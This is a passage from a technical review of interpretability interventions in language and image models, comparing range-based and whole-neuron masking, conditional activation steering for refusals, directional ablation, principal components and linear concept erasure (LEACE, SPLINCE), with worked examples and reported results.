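For the sports neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 6 becomes 0, 8 becomes 1.6, and 11 becomes 5.5. An activation just above 11 keeps its full value, so two nearly identical articles on either side of this edge can have quite different activations after the intervention. The jump is half as large as it would be with zeroing.

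The table uses the same normal distributions to show how much the gentler rule helps. It gives the average multiplier each rule applies, counting activations outside the range as multiplied by 1.

| Class of the input | Zeroing | Adaptive dampening |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Other, $d = 1$ | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Other, $d = 2$ | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Adaptive dampening preserves more of the activations from other classes, but it also preserves more of the target's. Part of any reduction in interference could therefore come from a weaker intervention. To show that the shape of the rule matters, an experiment would have to compare adaptive dampening with a constant factor that suppresses the target equally.

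The rule also shrinks activations towards zero, so it doesn't fully remove the problem of unfamiliar replacement values.

### Combining many weak detectors

Each neuron's gate acts as a weak detector of the target class, using only that neuron's value. At $d = 1$ with $\tau = 2.5$, the gate responds to 99% of target inputs but also to 93% of inputs from the other class.

That evidence can be strong even when each neuron is nearly useless alone. If 100 neurons each separate two classes by $d = 0.5$, a range with $\tau = 2.5$ on any one of them catches 98% of the other class. We can combine the neurons by dividing each one's activation by its standard deviation, reversing signs where necessary so that all the differences point the same way, and adding the results.

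The mean difference between the classes is $100 \times 0.5 = 50$. If the neurons vary independently within each class, the standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The sum therefore separates the classes by 5 standard deviations, and a cut-off halfway between the means puts only about 0.6% of each class on the wrong side. For independent neurons in general, the best weighted sum has a separation of

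$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}.$$

A weighted sum of activations measures the hidden state's position along a direction. Two classes can be far apart along one direction even if their ranges overlap on every neuron. This helps explain how GPT-2 can label about 94% of AG-News articles correctly even though half of the pairwise comparisons on its neurons show more than 50% overlap. The model's readout also uses weighted sums, so it can combine many small differences that ranges on individual neurons can't isolate.

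Counting how many neurons are in range recovers little of this information. In the example, an average of 98.8 of the 100 neurons would be in range on target inputs and 97.6 on the other class. The two counts differ by less than one standard deviation because the gate records only whether a value is in range, not where in the range it lies.

The calculation for 100 neurons is illustrative, and its assumption of independence is generous, because real neurons share inputs from earlier layers and are likely to be somewhat correlated. If the differences all point the same way and every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1 within each class, the sum's separation falls from 5 to about 1.5, and the error at the midpoint rises to about 22%. Correlations can also help, because a suitable weighted sum can cancel variation that several neurons share. How well a direction separates the classes therefore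 has to be measured for each model and layer.

### Gates that read the whole vector

A gate can instead make one decision from the whole hidden state and then apply or withhold the entire intervention. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed such a gate to make language models refuse only certain requests. Activation steering changes behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the hidden state. A vector that induces refusal can make the model refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike, so their method, CAST, adds it only when the prompt meets a condition:

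$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h,\ \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the refusal vector and $\alpha$ its strength. The condition vector $c$ represents a category of prompts, and $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the hidden state that lies along $c$. The function $f$ is 1 if the cosine similarity between $h$ and this part is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. The similarity simplifies to

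$$\text{sim}(h,\ \text{proj}_c h) = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|},$$

so the decision uses a weighted sum of all the coordinates, adjusted for the length of the hidden state. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to the projection.

They generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens, centred the averages, and took their direction of greatest variance as the condition vector. They then used a grid search to find the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. This gate therefore uses examples from outside the target category, unlike the ranges in NeuronLens.

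Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they hadn't used to build it. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful prompts but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones. In a version of Qwen 1.5, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on the harmless ones. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the gate may have detected differences in style as well as harmfulness.

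In another experiment, Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting the same base instructions to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or crime. They then restricted a model to one category by making it refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and in general for categories whose meaning was more distinct from the others. Similar classes remain difficult to handle even when a method uses the whole vector.

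CAST adds refusals rather than erasing a class, so its refusal rates can't be compared with the accuracy losses from masking. But the same kind of gate could control a mask. In the example with 100 independent neurons, a whole-vector gate at the midpoint would leave 99.4% of the other class's inputs unchanged, while separate ranges would mask about 98 of the 100 neurons on each of those inputs. The drawback is that the gate would apply the full mask to the remaining 0.6%.

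A successful mask of this kind would also reveal little about the neurons it covers. A perfect gate would provide all the selectivity, so any change large enough to alter the answer would meet the condition for ideal erasure, even if the masked neurons had nothing to do with the concept. This concern applies, to a lesser degree, to range-based masking. Lower interference shows that the selected neurons' values differ between classes, but not that the model uses those ranges to recognise the classes.

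*GAPS* (2026) combines a gate for each token with gates for individual neurons. It criticises earlier conditional steering methods for changing every neuron once their gate opens, including neurons that carry no information about the concept or already have a suitable value. One neuron gate keeps only neurons that distinguish the unwanted concept from the desired one. The other fits a normal distribution to each neuron's activations for each concept, and allows a change only if the current value is more likely under the unwanted concept.

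For two concepts with equal spread, this second gate places its boundary halfway between the means. At $d = 1$, it would act on 69% of the unwanted concept's activations and 31% of the desired concept's, compared with 99% and 93% for a range with $\tau = 2.5$. It leaves many more of the desired concept's activations unchanged, but misses nearly a third of the unwanted concept's.

In a task with many classes, the target's mean may lie between the means of two others. Masking only where the target is more likely than every other class would then also produce a range, but its edges would lie halfway to the neighbouring classes' means rather than a fixed number of standard deviations from the target's mean.

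## Experiments that compare range-based with whole-neuron masking

Haider and colleagues applied both kinds of mask to the same selected neurons, so the masks differed only in the range condition. In the main experiments, both masks set activations in the penultimate layer to zero. The researchers selected 50% of neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, and used $\tau = 2.5$ for the ranges.

### Accuracy on the target and on the other classes

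The table shows how much accuracy fell on the target class and, on average, on the other classes. A minus sign marks a gain.

| Model | Dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG-News | 0.271 | 0.261 | −0.012 | −0.013 |
| BERT | Emotions | 0.291 | 0.279 | −0.013 | −0.014 |
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
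| GPT-2 | AG-News | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.155 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.103 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.154 | 0.015 |
| Llama | AG-News | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.660 | 0.484 |
| Llama | Emotions | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.594 |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.663 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, range-based and whole-neuron masking removed the target almost equally well, but range-based masking did less harm to the other classes on every dataset. In GPT-2 on DBPedia-14, it avoided about nine tenths of the interference.

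The largest reduction in percentage points was in Llama on the same dataset, where the loss of accuracy on other classes fell from 0.912 with the whole-neuron mask to 0.663 with the range-based mask. This matches the reduction of up to 25 points that Haider and colleagues claimed in the first version of their paper. However, Llama had answered all these items correctly before masking, so it still got two thirds of the items from other classes wrong with the range-based mask. With the whole-neuron mask it got 9% right, little better than guessing among 14 labels.

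Range-based masking tends to help more when the recorded activations separate the classes better. Of the six GPT-2 and Llama cases, GPT-2 on DBPedia-14 had the largest share of class pairs with low overlap and the largest relative reduction in interference, 90%. Llama on Emotions had the smallest share and the smallest reduction, 15%.

Neither mask reduced BERT's accuracy on the other classes, so its accuracy can't show whether masking ranges helps. The masks also failed to erase the target class. On DBPedia-14, BERT kept almost all its correct answers on that class. Its average confidence in them fell from 0.99 to about 0.2, but with 14 classes that can still be the highest probability.

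In Llama, range-based masking did less harm to the other classes than whole-neuron masking for all 24 targets in the three datasets, and in GPT-2 it did so for 22 of 24. For one DBPedia-14 target in GPT-2 (class 13, written works in the dataset's usual numbering), the loss on the other classes was 0.393 with whole-neuron masking and 0.018 with range-based masking. In the two exceptions, whole-neuron masking had done little harm. The loss rose from 0.003 to 0.026 for natural places in DBPedia-14 and from 0.024 to 0.080 for Sci/Tech in AG-News.

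On the two-class datasets of film reviews, IMDB and SST2, masking ranges instead of whole neurons made almost no difference. In Llama, it reduced the loss on the other class by at most two points. Haider and colleagues suggest that models encode such broad concepts more redundantly. Another possible reason is that positive and negative reviews produce similar activations, so a wide range around one class also covers activations from the other.

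### Confidence

In BERT, the benefit of range-based masking appears in the model's confidence. On Emotions, whole-neuron masking lowered the average probability of the correct label for other classes by 0.265, while range-based masking lowered it by 0.069. On AG-News, the drops were 0.074 and 0.009. Confidence in the target class fell by almost the same amount under both masks.

With GPT-2 on AG-News, by contrast, the range-based mask lowered confidence in the other classes more than the whole-neuron mask did, by 0.223 compared with 0.163 when averaged over the four targets. Most of the range-based mask's effect on other classes came from two targets. The drop in confidence was 0.306 with the range-based mask and 0.132 with the whole-neuron mask when the target was Business (class 2), and 0.510 and 0.037 respectively when it was Sci/Tech (class 3).

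In the Sci/Tech case, the average probability of the correct label on other topics fell from 0.94 to 0.43, but accuracy fell only from 95% to 87%. The model still usually chose the right topic, but with much less confidence. Haider and colleagues don't explain this result. One possibility is that the range-based mask zeroes a different subset of the selected neurons on each input, and some of these subsets leave values that work less well for the readout than if all the selected neurons were zeroed.

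### Effects on ordinary text

Range-based masking also did less damage than whole-neuron masking on Wikipedia text. With the masks for AG-News, Llama's perplexity rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when whole neurons were set to zero, and to 8.0 with range-based masking. The masks for the other two datasets gave similar figures.

Whole-neuron masking lowered the MMLU score from 0.53 to between 0.507 and 0.526, depending on the dataset, while range-based masking left it between 0.526 and 0.535. These differences probably reflect different answers to only a few questions, so they don't support strong conclusions.

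The lower perplexity doesn't show that the ranges separate one class from another. The ranges come from activations at the token where the model is about to give a label. Most tokens in ordinary text don't precede a label, and their activations may fall outside the range for that reason alone. Masking a range that covered every class's activations equally could therefore still have little effect on ordinary text.

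### A re-test in two other models

Fereidouni and colleagues got this kind of result when they tested both masks on Gemma-2-2B, masking the top 20% or 30% of neurons just before the readout. Their tasks included labeling individual words by part of speech and by type of named entity.

| Dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range | Perplexity rise, whole neuron | Perplexity rise, range |
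|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.710 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.547 | 22.9 | 2.3 |
| AG-News | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.187 | 0.194 | 16.9 | 1.0 |
| Emotions | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 17.4 | 0.8 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| Named entities | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 23.6 | 2.0 |

Masking ranges instead of whole neurons reduced the rise in perplexity at least tenfold on all five datasets. But on four of them, it changed the accuracy loss on other classes by less than one point. So in Gemma, the ranges distinguished classification prompts from ordinary text far better than they distinguished one class from another.

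Range-based masking helped slightly more in a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 model. Compared with whole-neuron masking, it reduced the loss on other classes from 0.171 to 0.130 on AG-News and from 0.047 to 0.032 on DBPedia-14, with similar losses on the target class.

This appears to be the only re-test so far, and it isn't independent, because three of its four authors also worked on NeuronLens.

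Fereidouni and colleagues also tested a method that takes the other classes into account, which they call Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). It keeps the same range around the target's mean, but scales each activation inside it according to how likely that value is under each class:

$$\tilde h_j = \left(1 - \frac{f_{j,c}(h_j)}{\sum_m f_{j,m}(h_j)}\right) h_j$$

Here $f_{j,m}$ is the estimated density of neuron $j$'s activations for class $m$, and $c$ is the target class. If only the target class produces a given activation value, the fraction is 1 and the method sets the activation to zero. If all classes produce the value equally often, the fraction is one divided by the number of classes, so the activation keeps 75% of its value in a four-class task and about 93% in a 14-class task.

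On AG-News in Gemma, APP lowered target accuracy by 0.356 and accuracy on the other topics by only 0.008. The drop on the target was larger than with range-based masking, and there was almost none of the interference. On DBPedia-14, accuracy on the other classes also fell little, by 0.013, but target accuracy fell by only 0.126, about a third of the drop with range-based masking. With 14 classes, APP's rule barely changes an activation unless the neuron distinguishes the target well. APP also acts on all neurons rather than a selected share, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the other classes' distributions.

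### Width, layer and share of neurons

The GPT-2 test of range widths, which supported a $\tau$ near 2.5, seems to have used a smaller mask than the main experiment. Accuracy on the target was 61% at $\tau = 2.4$, while the main experiment reduced it to about 10% with the same model and dataset. The test therefore supports this width for a mask that only partly removes the target.

Haider and colleagues also compared the 12 layers of GPT-2 on Emotions, with masks covering 20% of neurons. The table shows the loss in accuracy for six of the layers. Each value is an average over the six target emotions, calculated from the published figures for each class.

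| Layer | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.154 | 0.532 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 0.686 | 0.384 | 0.773 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.509 | 0.565 | 0.443 | 0.437 |
| 10 | 0.430 | 0.533 | 0.138 | 0.228 |
| 11 | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.246 | 0.232 |
| 12 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.060 | 0.045 |

In layers 9 to 11, masking ranges instead of whole neurons barely made the intervention more specific. The gap between the loss on the target emotion and the loss on other emotions grew by six points in layer 9 and by one or two points in layers 10 and 11. In layer 10, range-based masking harmed the other emotions more than whole-neuron masking did for four of the six targets.

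Only layer 12 combined a large loss on the target with little interference, and the whole-neuron mask was already fairly selective there. Layer 12 is GPT-2's last, so "penultimate layer" in the main experiments may mean the last layer before the readout. If so, no later transformer layer could compensate for the mask in GPT-2.

At least 84% of the values in any distribution lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, so on target inputs both masks should zero nearly the same neurons and lower target accuracy by similar amounts. The drops are similar in layer 12, but not in the early layers. In layer 2, the whole-neuron mask lowered target accuracy by 0.677 and the range-based mask by only 0.154. Either the few neurons that the range-based mask didn't zero were unusually important, or the estimated ranges didn't fit the test activations.

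Layer 10 has the reverse pattern. For one emotion (class 1), the loss on the target rose from 0.389 with whole-neuron masking to 0.899 with range-based masking, even though the range-based mask can only zero a subset of the same neurons. This could happen if the neurons it left unmasked had effects that the masked neurons normally cancel.

For GPT-2, Haider and colleagues also varied the share of neurons covered by the mask. Accuracy fell steeply once whole-neuron masking covered more than half the neurons, but with range-based masking it declined gradually up to 100%. The comparison at 100% is an easy test for range-based masking. Whole-neuron masking has to fail there because zeroing every neuron gives the readout the same input for every text.

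Comparing moderate masks is more useful. On Emotions, zeroing 20% of whole neurons in layer 12 lowered accuracy by 0.571 on the target concept and 0.060 on the others. In the main experiment, a range-based mask on 50% of neurons lowered accuracy by 0.737 on the target and 0.044 on the others. The range-based mask therefore removed more of the target with slightly less interference, even though it covered more neurons. Range-based masking also makes the exact share of neurons masked less important.

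### Other replacement values

Range-based masking also reduced interference when the mask replaced activations with something other than zero. The table shows plain averages over the 14 DBPedia-14 targets in Llama, so its figures for zeroing differ slightly from the trimmed means in the first table.

| Replacement | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range | Perplexity rise, whole neuron | Perplexity rise, range |
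|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.901 | 0.665 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Mean on Wikipedia text | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.632 | 0.410 | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| Constant dampening | 0.708 | 0.695 | 0.318 | 0.235 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive dampening | – | 0.694 | – | 0.191 | – | 0.5 |

On this dataset, replacing whole neurons with their means harmed the other classes slightly less than range-based zeroing did, so changing the replacement value reduced interference about as much as adding a range. However, whole-neuron mean replacement raised perplexity far more and harmed the target class slightly less. Combining mean replacement with a range worked better than either alone.

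With mean replacement, masking ranges instead of whole neurons helped much less on the other datasets. It reduced the average loss on other classes from 0.377 to 0.330 on AG-News and from 0.666 to 0.616 on Emotions. On AG-News, replacing whole neurons with their means raised perplexity by 21 to 23 points, far more than on DBPedia-14.

Haider and colleagues recommend adaptive dampening, which weakens an activation most when it is close to the target's mean. This method harmed other classes the least, but it left average accuracy on the target class at 31%, compared with 6% for range-based mean replacement. For natural places and buildings, it lowered target accuracy by only about 0.24. Its advantage over mean replacement may therefore come largely from removing less of the target class.

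The strength of constant dampening is uncertain because Haider and colleagues give the factor as 0.5 in the text but 0.125 above the results. A factor of 0.5 would halve each activation, while 0.125 would remove seven eighths of it.

### Predicting pronouns, punctuation and verbs

Haider and colleagues also tested much narrower concepts, each consisting of one or two possible next words or symbols. For each concept, they collected 500 text samples from WikiText, used 400 to rank neurons and estimate ranges, and tested Llama on the remaining 100. The table shows averages over the concepts in each group.

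| Group | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range | Perplexity rise, whole neuron | Perplexity rise, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Final punctuation | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Opening brackets | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Verb forms | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

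These are the best results for range-based masking in Llama. For the verb "has", the whole-neuron mask lowered accuracy by 0.33 on the target and 0.36 on the other verb forms, so it wasn't selective. The range-based mask lowered accuracy by 0.45 on the target and 0.04 on the other forms. When the target was "does", accuracy on the other forms rose by 0.15, perhaps because Llama had been choosing "does" too often.

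With 100 test samples per concept, a single accuracy measurement can easily be off by five points, but the difference between the masks is usually larger.

The whole-neuron masks also did less harm here than in the main experiments. Haider and colleagues masked a smaller share of neurons (20%, at least in their comparison of rankings) and ranked them by the difference between class means. For pronouns, ranking by mean absolute activation, as in the main experiments, increased the loss on other pronouns from 0.24 to 0.35 and the rise in perplexity from 2.0 to 8.9. This suggests that the ranking and mask size in the main experiments caused part of the large interference in Llama.

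### Comparison with steering

Haider and colleagues also removed classes by steering. In layer 14 of Llama, they subtracted twice the difference between the average activations of the target class and the other classes. They compared this with range-based masking of the whole hidden state at $\tau = 1$.

| AG-News target | Target, steering | Target, range | Others, steering | Others, range | Perplexity rise, steering | Perplexity rise, range |
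|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World (class 0) | 0.033 | 0.950 | 0.156 | 0.188 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Sports (class 1) | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.011 | 0.338 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Business (class 2) | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.350 | 0.287 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sci/Tech (class 3) | 0.983 | 0.887 | 0.033 | 0.392 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Haider and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable except on World, where steering failed. For Sports and Sci/Tech, however, steering was much more selective. It removed the target almost completely and lowered accuracy on the other topics by only 0.011 and 0.033, compared with 0.338 and 0.392 for range-based masking. Steering also raised perplexity somewhat more.

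They conclude from the failure on World that the topic has no clear steering direction, but another of their experiments contradicts this. When they calculated the vector from the last token instead of averaging over all tokens, steering lowered accuracy by 0.938 on World and by only 0.025 on the other topics, though it also raised perplexity by 3.8.

In the same experiment, they combined the two methods by steering each coordinate only when its activation was in the target's range. This reduced the rise in perplexity by more than half for every target. It also halved the loss on other topics when the target was Sports, from 0.275 to 0.137, but increased it for Business and Sci/Tech. On average, the loss on other topics rose from 0.244 without ranges to 0.259 with them. As in Gemma, ranges reduced the damage to ordinary text but didn't reduce interference between classes.

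Another alternative, directional ablation, removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the difference vector. In this experiment, it reduced accuracy on the other topics by at least 0.917 and raised perplexity by about 900 to 1,070 points. It is surprising that removing a single direction did so much damage. The direction may have contained a large component common to all inputs, in which case the result is weak evidence about how Llama stores the topics.

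The range-based results suggest that the main experiment used an unfavourable setting for range-based masking. With $\tau = 1$ on the whole vector, the average losses on AG-News were 0.931 on the target and 0.301 on the others. In the main experiment, with $\tau = 2.5$ on 30% of neurons, they were 0.935 and 0.484. A narrower range on more neurons seems to remove the target about as well, with much less interference. However, Llama's confidence before masking differed between the two experiments, so the samples or prompts probably differed too. Only a direct comparison could confirm that the narrower range on more neurons works better.

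### Ranges on learned features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite a model's activations as a sum of learned features, each of which should respond to fewer concepts than a neuron does. Haider and colleagues tested whether range-based masking still helps with such features, using two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. For each class, they took the features that were active on at least 10% of its training items and masked the fifth with the highest activations, which was about 81 features per class in the smaller SAE and 59 in the larger.

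On DBPedia-14, range-based masking caused a smaller loss on other classes than whole-neuron masking: 0.140 instead of 0.169 with the smaller dictionary, and 0.098 instead of 0.175 with the larger one. Perplexity rose by 1.0 instead of 9.5 with the smaller dictionary, and by 0.3 instead of 6.2 with the larger one. Fereidouni and colleagues, who report the same experiment, give losses on the target class of about 0.32 and 0.39 for the two dictionaries, almost identical for both kinds of mask.

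The improvement suggests that some of the masked features still respond to several classes at different levels. If every masked feature had responded only to the target class, range-based masking would have had no interference to remove.

The benefit varies, though. Fereidouni and colleagues tested four dictionaries on AG-News. Masking ranges instead of whole features cut the loss on other topics by as much as 25 points, but raised it by one point in the dictionary where masking whole features had done the least harm (a loss of 0.071).

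### How far the design supports the comparison

The comparison is fairly direct because both masks use the same neurons and the loss on the target is reported. Zeroing only the activations inside the range removes the target about as well as zeroing all of them. But this doesn't show that the position of the range matters, because the range-based mask also zeroes fewer activations on inputs from other classes. Any rule that left some of those activations unchanged could reduce interference.

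A stricter test would compare range-based masking with a mask that leaves the same number of activations unmasked on each input from another class but chooses them at random. If range-based masking still did better, its advantage would come from which activations it leaves unmasked, not just how many. Haider and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

The experiments also don't compare separate ranges for each neuron with a single gate that uses the whole hidden state, so it is unclear whether the interference that remained in Llama comes from real overlap between the classes or only from treating each neuron separately.

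The equal losses on the target class are limited evidence in Llama. On DBPedia-14, both masks removed almost all performance on that class, so a smaller whole-neuron mask might have done the same with less damage to the other classes. The comparison of 20% and 50% masks is evidence against this for GPT-2 on Emotions, but there is no equivalent comparison for Llama.

The choice of test items also affects the Llama figures. On every dataset except Emotions, the main Llama results start at 100% accuracy, so masking can only add errors. This probably makes the losses on those datasets larger than they would be on an unselected sample, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two masks, since the same bias affects both.

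The results tables have no error bars, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the large differences on DBPedia-14. If each class has 200 test items, as the steps between the published accuracies suggest, the average over the other 13 classes is based on 2,600 items and has a standard error of at most about one point. This doesn't include variation between training runs or prompts. Fereidouni and colleagues say that their tables come from a single representative run and that repeating some experiments gave identical outcomes. However, their code uses a fixed random seed, so identical outcomes are weak evidence that the results would hold with other samples.

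Haider and colleagues published the final version in 2026 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, and the paper's record links to a public OpenReview forum. They called activation ranges the true fundamental unit of interpretability in the first version, but in the final abstract they only hypothesize that working with ranges can make interpretation and intervention more precise.

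## Interventions on directions and learned features

Neuron masks can act only along the axes of the hidden state. If a model represents sports along a direction that involves hundreds of neurons, those neurons probably also carry parts of other concepts, and a mask removes those parts too. A distributed intervention changes the hidden state along the sports direction without changing anything at right angles to it. How well this spares another concept depends on the angle between that concept's direction and the sports direction.

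### Removing one direction

The simplest way to find a class's direction is to subtract the average hidden state of the other classes from the average for the target. Scaled to length 1, this difference of means gives a direction $u$. Directional ablation removes the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the sports direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the business direction is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it. A sports article of strength 5 has the activations (3, 4), and an equally strong business article has (4, −3). Ablating the sports direction changes the sports article's activations to (0, 0) and leaves the business article's activations unchanged. Zeroing the second neuron would also stop the model from recognising the sports article, but it would lower the business article's score from 5 to 3.2.

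If the business direction were (1, 0) instead, it would no longer be at right angles to the sports direction. The business article would be (5, 0), and ablating sports would turn it into (3.2, −2.4), again lowering its business score from 5 to 3.2. In general, a concept at an angle $\theta$ to the ablated direction keeps $\sin^2\theta$ of its score, which is 75% at 60° and 97% at 80°.

Overlap therefore remains a problem for distributed methods, but between directions instead of neurons, because a model in superposition can't keep all its features at right angles. The overlap can be much smaller, though. Masking half of BERT's 768 coordinates removes about half of an unrelated, randomly oriented concept, while ablating one direction removes about 0.13% of it on average. This advantage depends on the target concept lying along one direction.

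In a multi-class task, the difference between one class's mean and the mean of the rest contains a little of every other class. Suppose the averages of four topics have equal length and are at right angles. Ablating the difference between the sports average and the average of the other three turns an average sports article into an equal mixture of all four topics. An average business article keeps 92% of its business score and gains a sports score of 25%, so the model would still label it correctly. With only two classes, the same operation moves both averages to the midpoint between them, so it can't erase one class without erasing the other.

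Steering subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction from every input, including inputs without the target concept. In the first example, subtracting five units of sports from the business article (4, −3) gives (1, −7). Its business score is still 5, but its sports score is now −5, a value that real articles may never produce. This may be one reason steering in Llama harmed some AG-News topics and spared others.

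Directional ablation can also produce values outside the model's usual range. If all inputs average 50 along the direction and sports articles average 55, setting this component to zero moves every input by about 50, as may have happened in Llama. Setting it to the overall average would move most inputs by only a few units.

### Directions of greatest variance

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Finding them requires no labels.

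Dey and colleagues ranked neurons and components by the share of variance they explain, ablated them in each layer and measured the effect on ImageNet accuracy. The most important components captured more of the variance than the most important neurons and strongly affected the network's function. In a user study, they were also significantly easier for people to interpret.

Earlier studies of image networks suggest the opposite about interpretability. *Network Dissection* (2017) rotated the 256 channels of the fifth convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. The rotation loses no information, but the rotated units included 80% fewer detectors of distinct visual concepts. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise calls the poor interpretability of principal components a major limitation.

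These findings can be reconciled, because a rotation that ignores the data mixes useful directions with useless ones, while Dey and colleagues picked out the directions with the most variance. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with a later comparison on DINOv2, an image transformer. It scored how similar a unit's most activating images are to each other, and how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation. With only the leading quarter of components, the prediction score was 14.5, compared with 10.5 for neurons, but the similarity score was slightly lower. With all the components, both scores were lower than for neurons.

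Even an interpretable component may be a poor target for removing a concept. In the example where sports lies along (0.6, 0.8) and business along (1, 0), if the two vary independently and equally, the first principal component lies halfway between them and explains 80% of the variance. Ablating it would damage both concepts equally. Dey and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which shows how much a network depends on a direction but not which classes lose accuracy.

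### Erasing what linear classifiers can use

Linear concept erasure starts from a condition on the edited vectors. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, require that the edited hidden state $h'$ has no covariance with the concept label $z$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h', z) = 0$$

For a yes-or-no concept, this means that inputs with and without the concept have the same average hidden state. It guarantees linear guardedness: no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as the one in logistic regression. Among all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant and meet the condition, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change:

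$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean hidden state, $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, and the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse. The factor $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ whitens the vector, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. $P$ then selects the directions that carry the concept, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one whitened direction for a yes-or-no concept.

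Because of the whitening, LEACE can remove one concept without damaging a second, even when their original directions overlap. Suppose articles vary independently in whether they are about sports ($s = \pm 1$) and whether they are about the United States ($b = \pm 1$). The hidden state is $h = s\,(0.6, 0.8) + b\,(1, 0)$, so an American sports article is (1.6, 0.8). Ablating the sports direction changes this to (0.64, −0.48), which weakens the American signal.

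Only sports affects the second neuron, so LEACE estimates $s$ from that neuron alone and subtracts exactly $s\,(0.6, 0.8)$. This leaves (1, 0), with the American signal fully intact. LEACE treats concepts as being at right angles if they are uncorrelated after accounting for all the other variation. A third independent concept in the same two neurons would prevent this clean separation, because erasing sports leaves only one dimension for the other two.

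LEACE can't avoid damaging a concept that is correlated with the one it erases. Suppose that 80% of sports articles are about the United States but only 20% of other articles are, so the correlation between $s$ and $b$ is 0.6. LEACE then leaves $b - 0.6s$ along the American direction. This signal is 0.4 for American sports articles and 1.6 for other American articles. For foreign articles, it is −1.6 for sports and −0.4 for everything else.

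The average is zero both for sports articles and for the rest, so the edit meets the condition. Among American articles alone, however, a cut-off at 1 separates the sports articles from the others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes LEACE's global guarantee from a stricter condition that must hold within each category of the task.

SPLINCE, a method from 2025, tries to protect a second concept explicitly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares its constraints with those of LEACE. If $g_c$ is the covariance of the hidden state with the concept to erase and $g_y$ its covariance with the task label to preserve, SPLINCE looks for a linear map $P$ with

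$$Pg_c = 0, \qquad Pg_y = g_y.$$

In the example, SPLINCE must amplify the remaining signal $b - 0.6s$ by a factor of 1.56 to preserve the covariance with the American label. If the correlation were 0.9, the factor would be above 5. Amplification can help a readout that keeps its old weights, but it doesn't restore lost information, and it enlarges the gap between American sports articles and other American articles.

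Belrose and colleagues also derived a more targeted version for cases where the true label is known at the time of the edit. It shifts all examples with the same label by a constant so that the group averages coincide, which leaves the variation within each group unchanged. Because it needs the label, this version can't be used directly to change a model's answers on new, unlabelled text.

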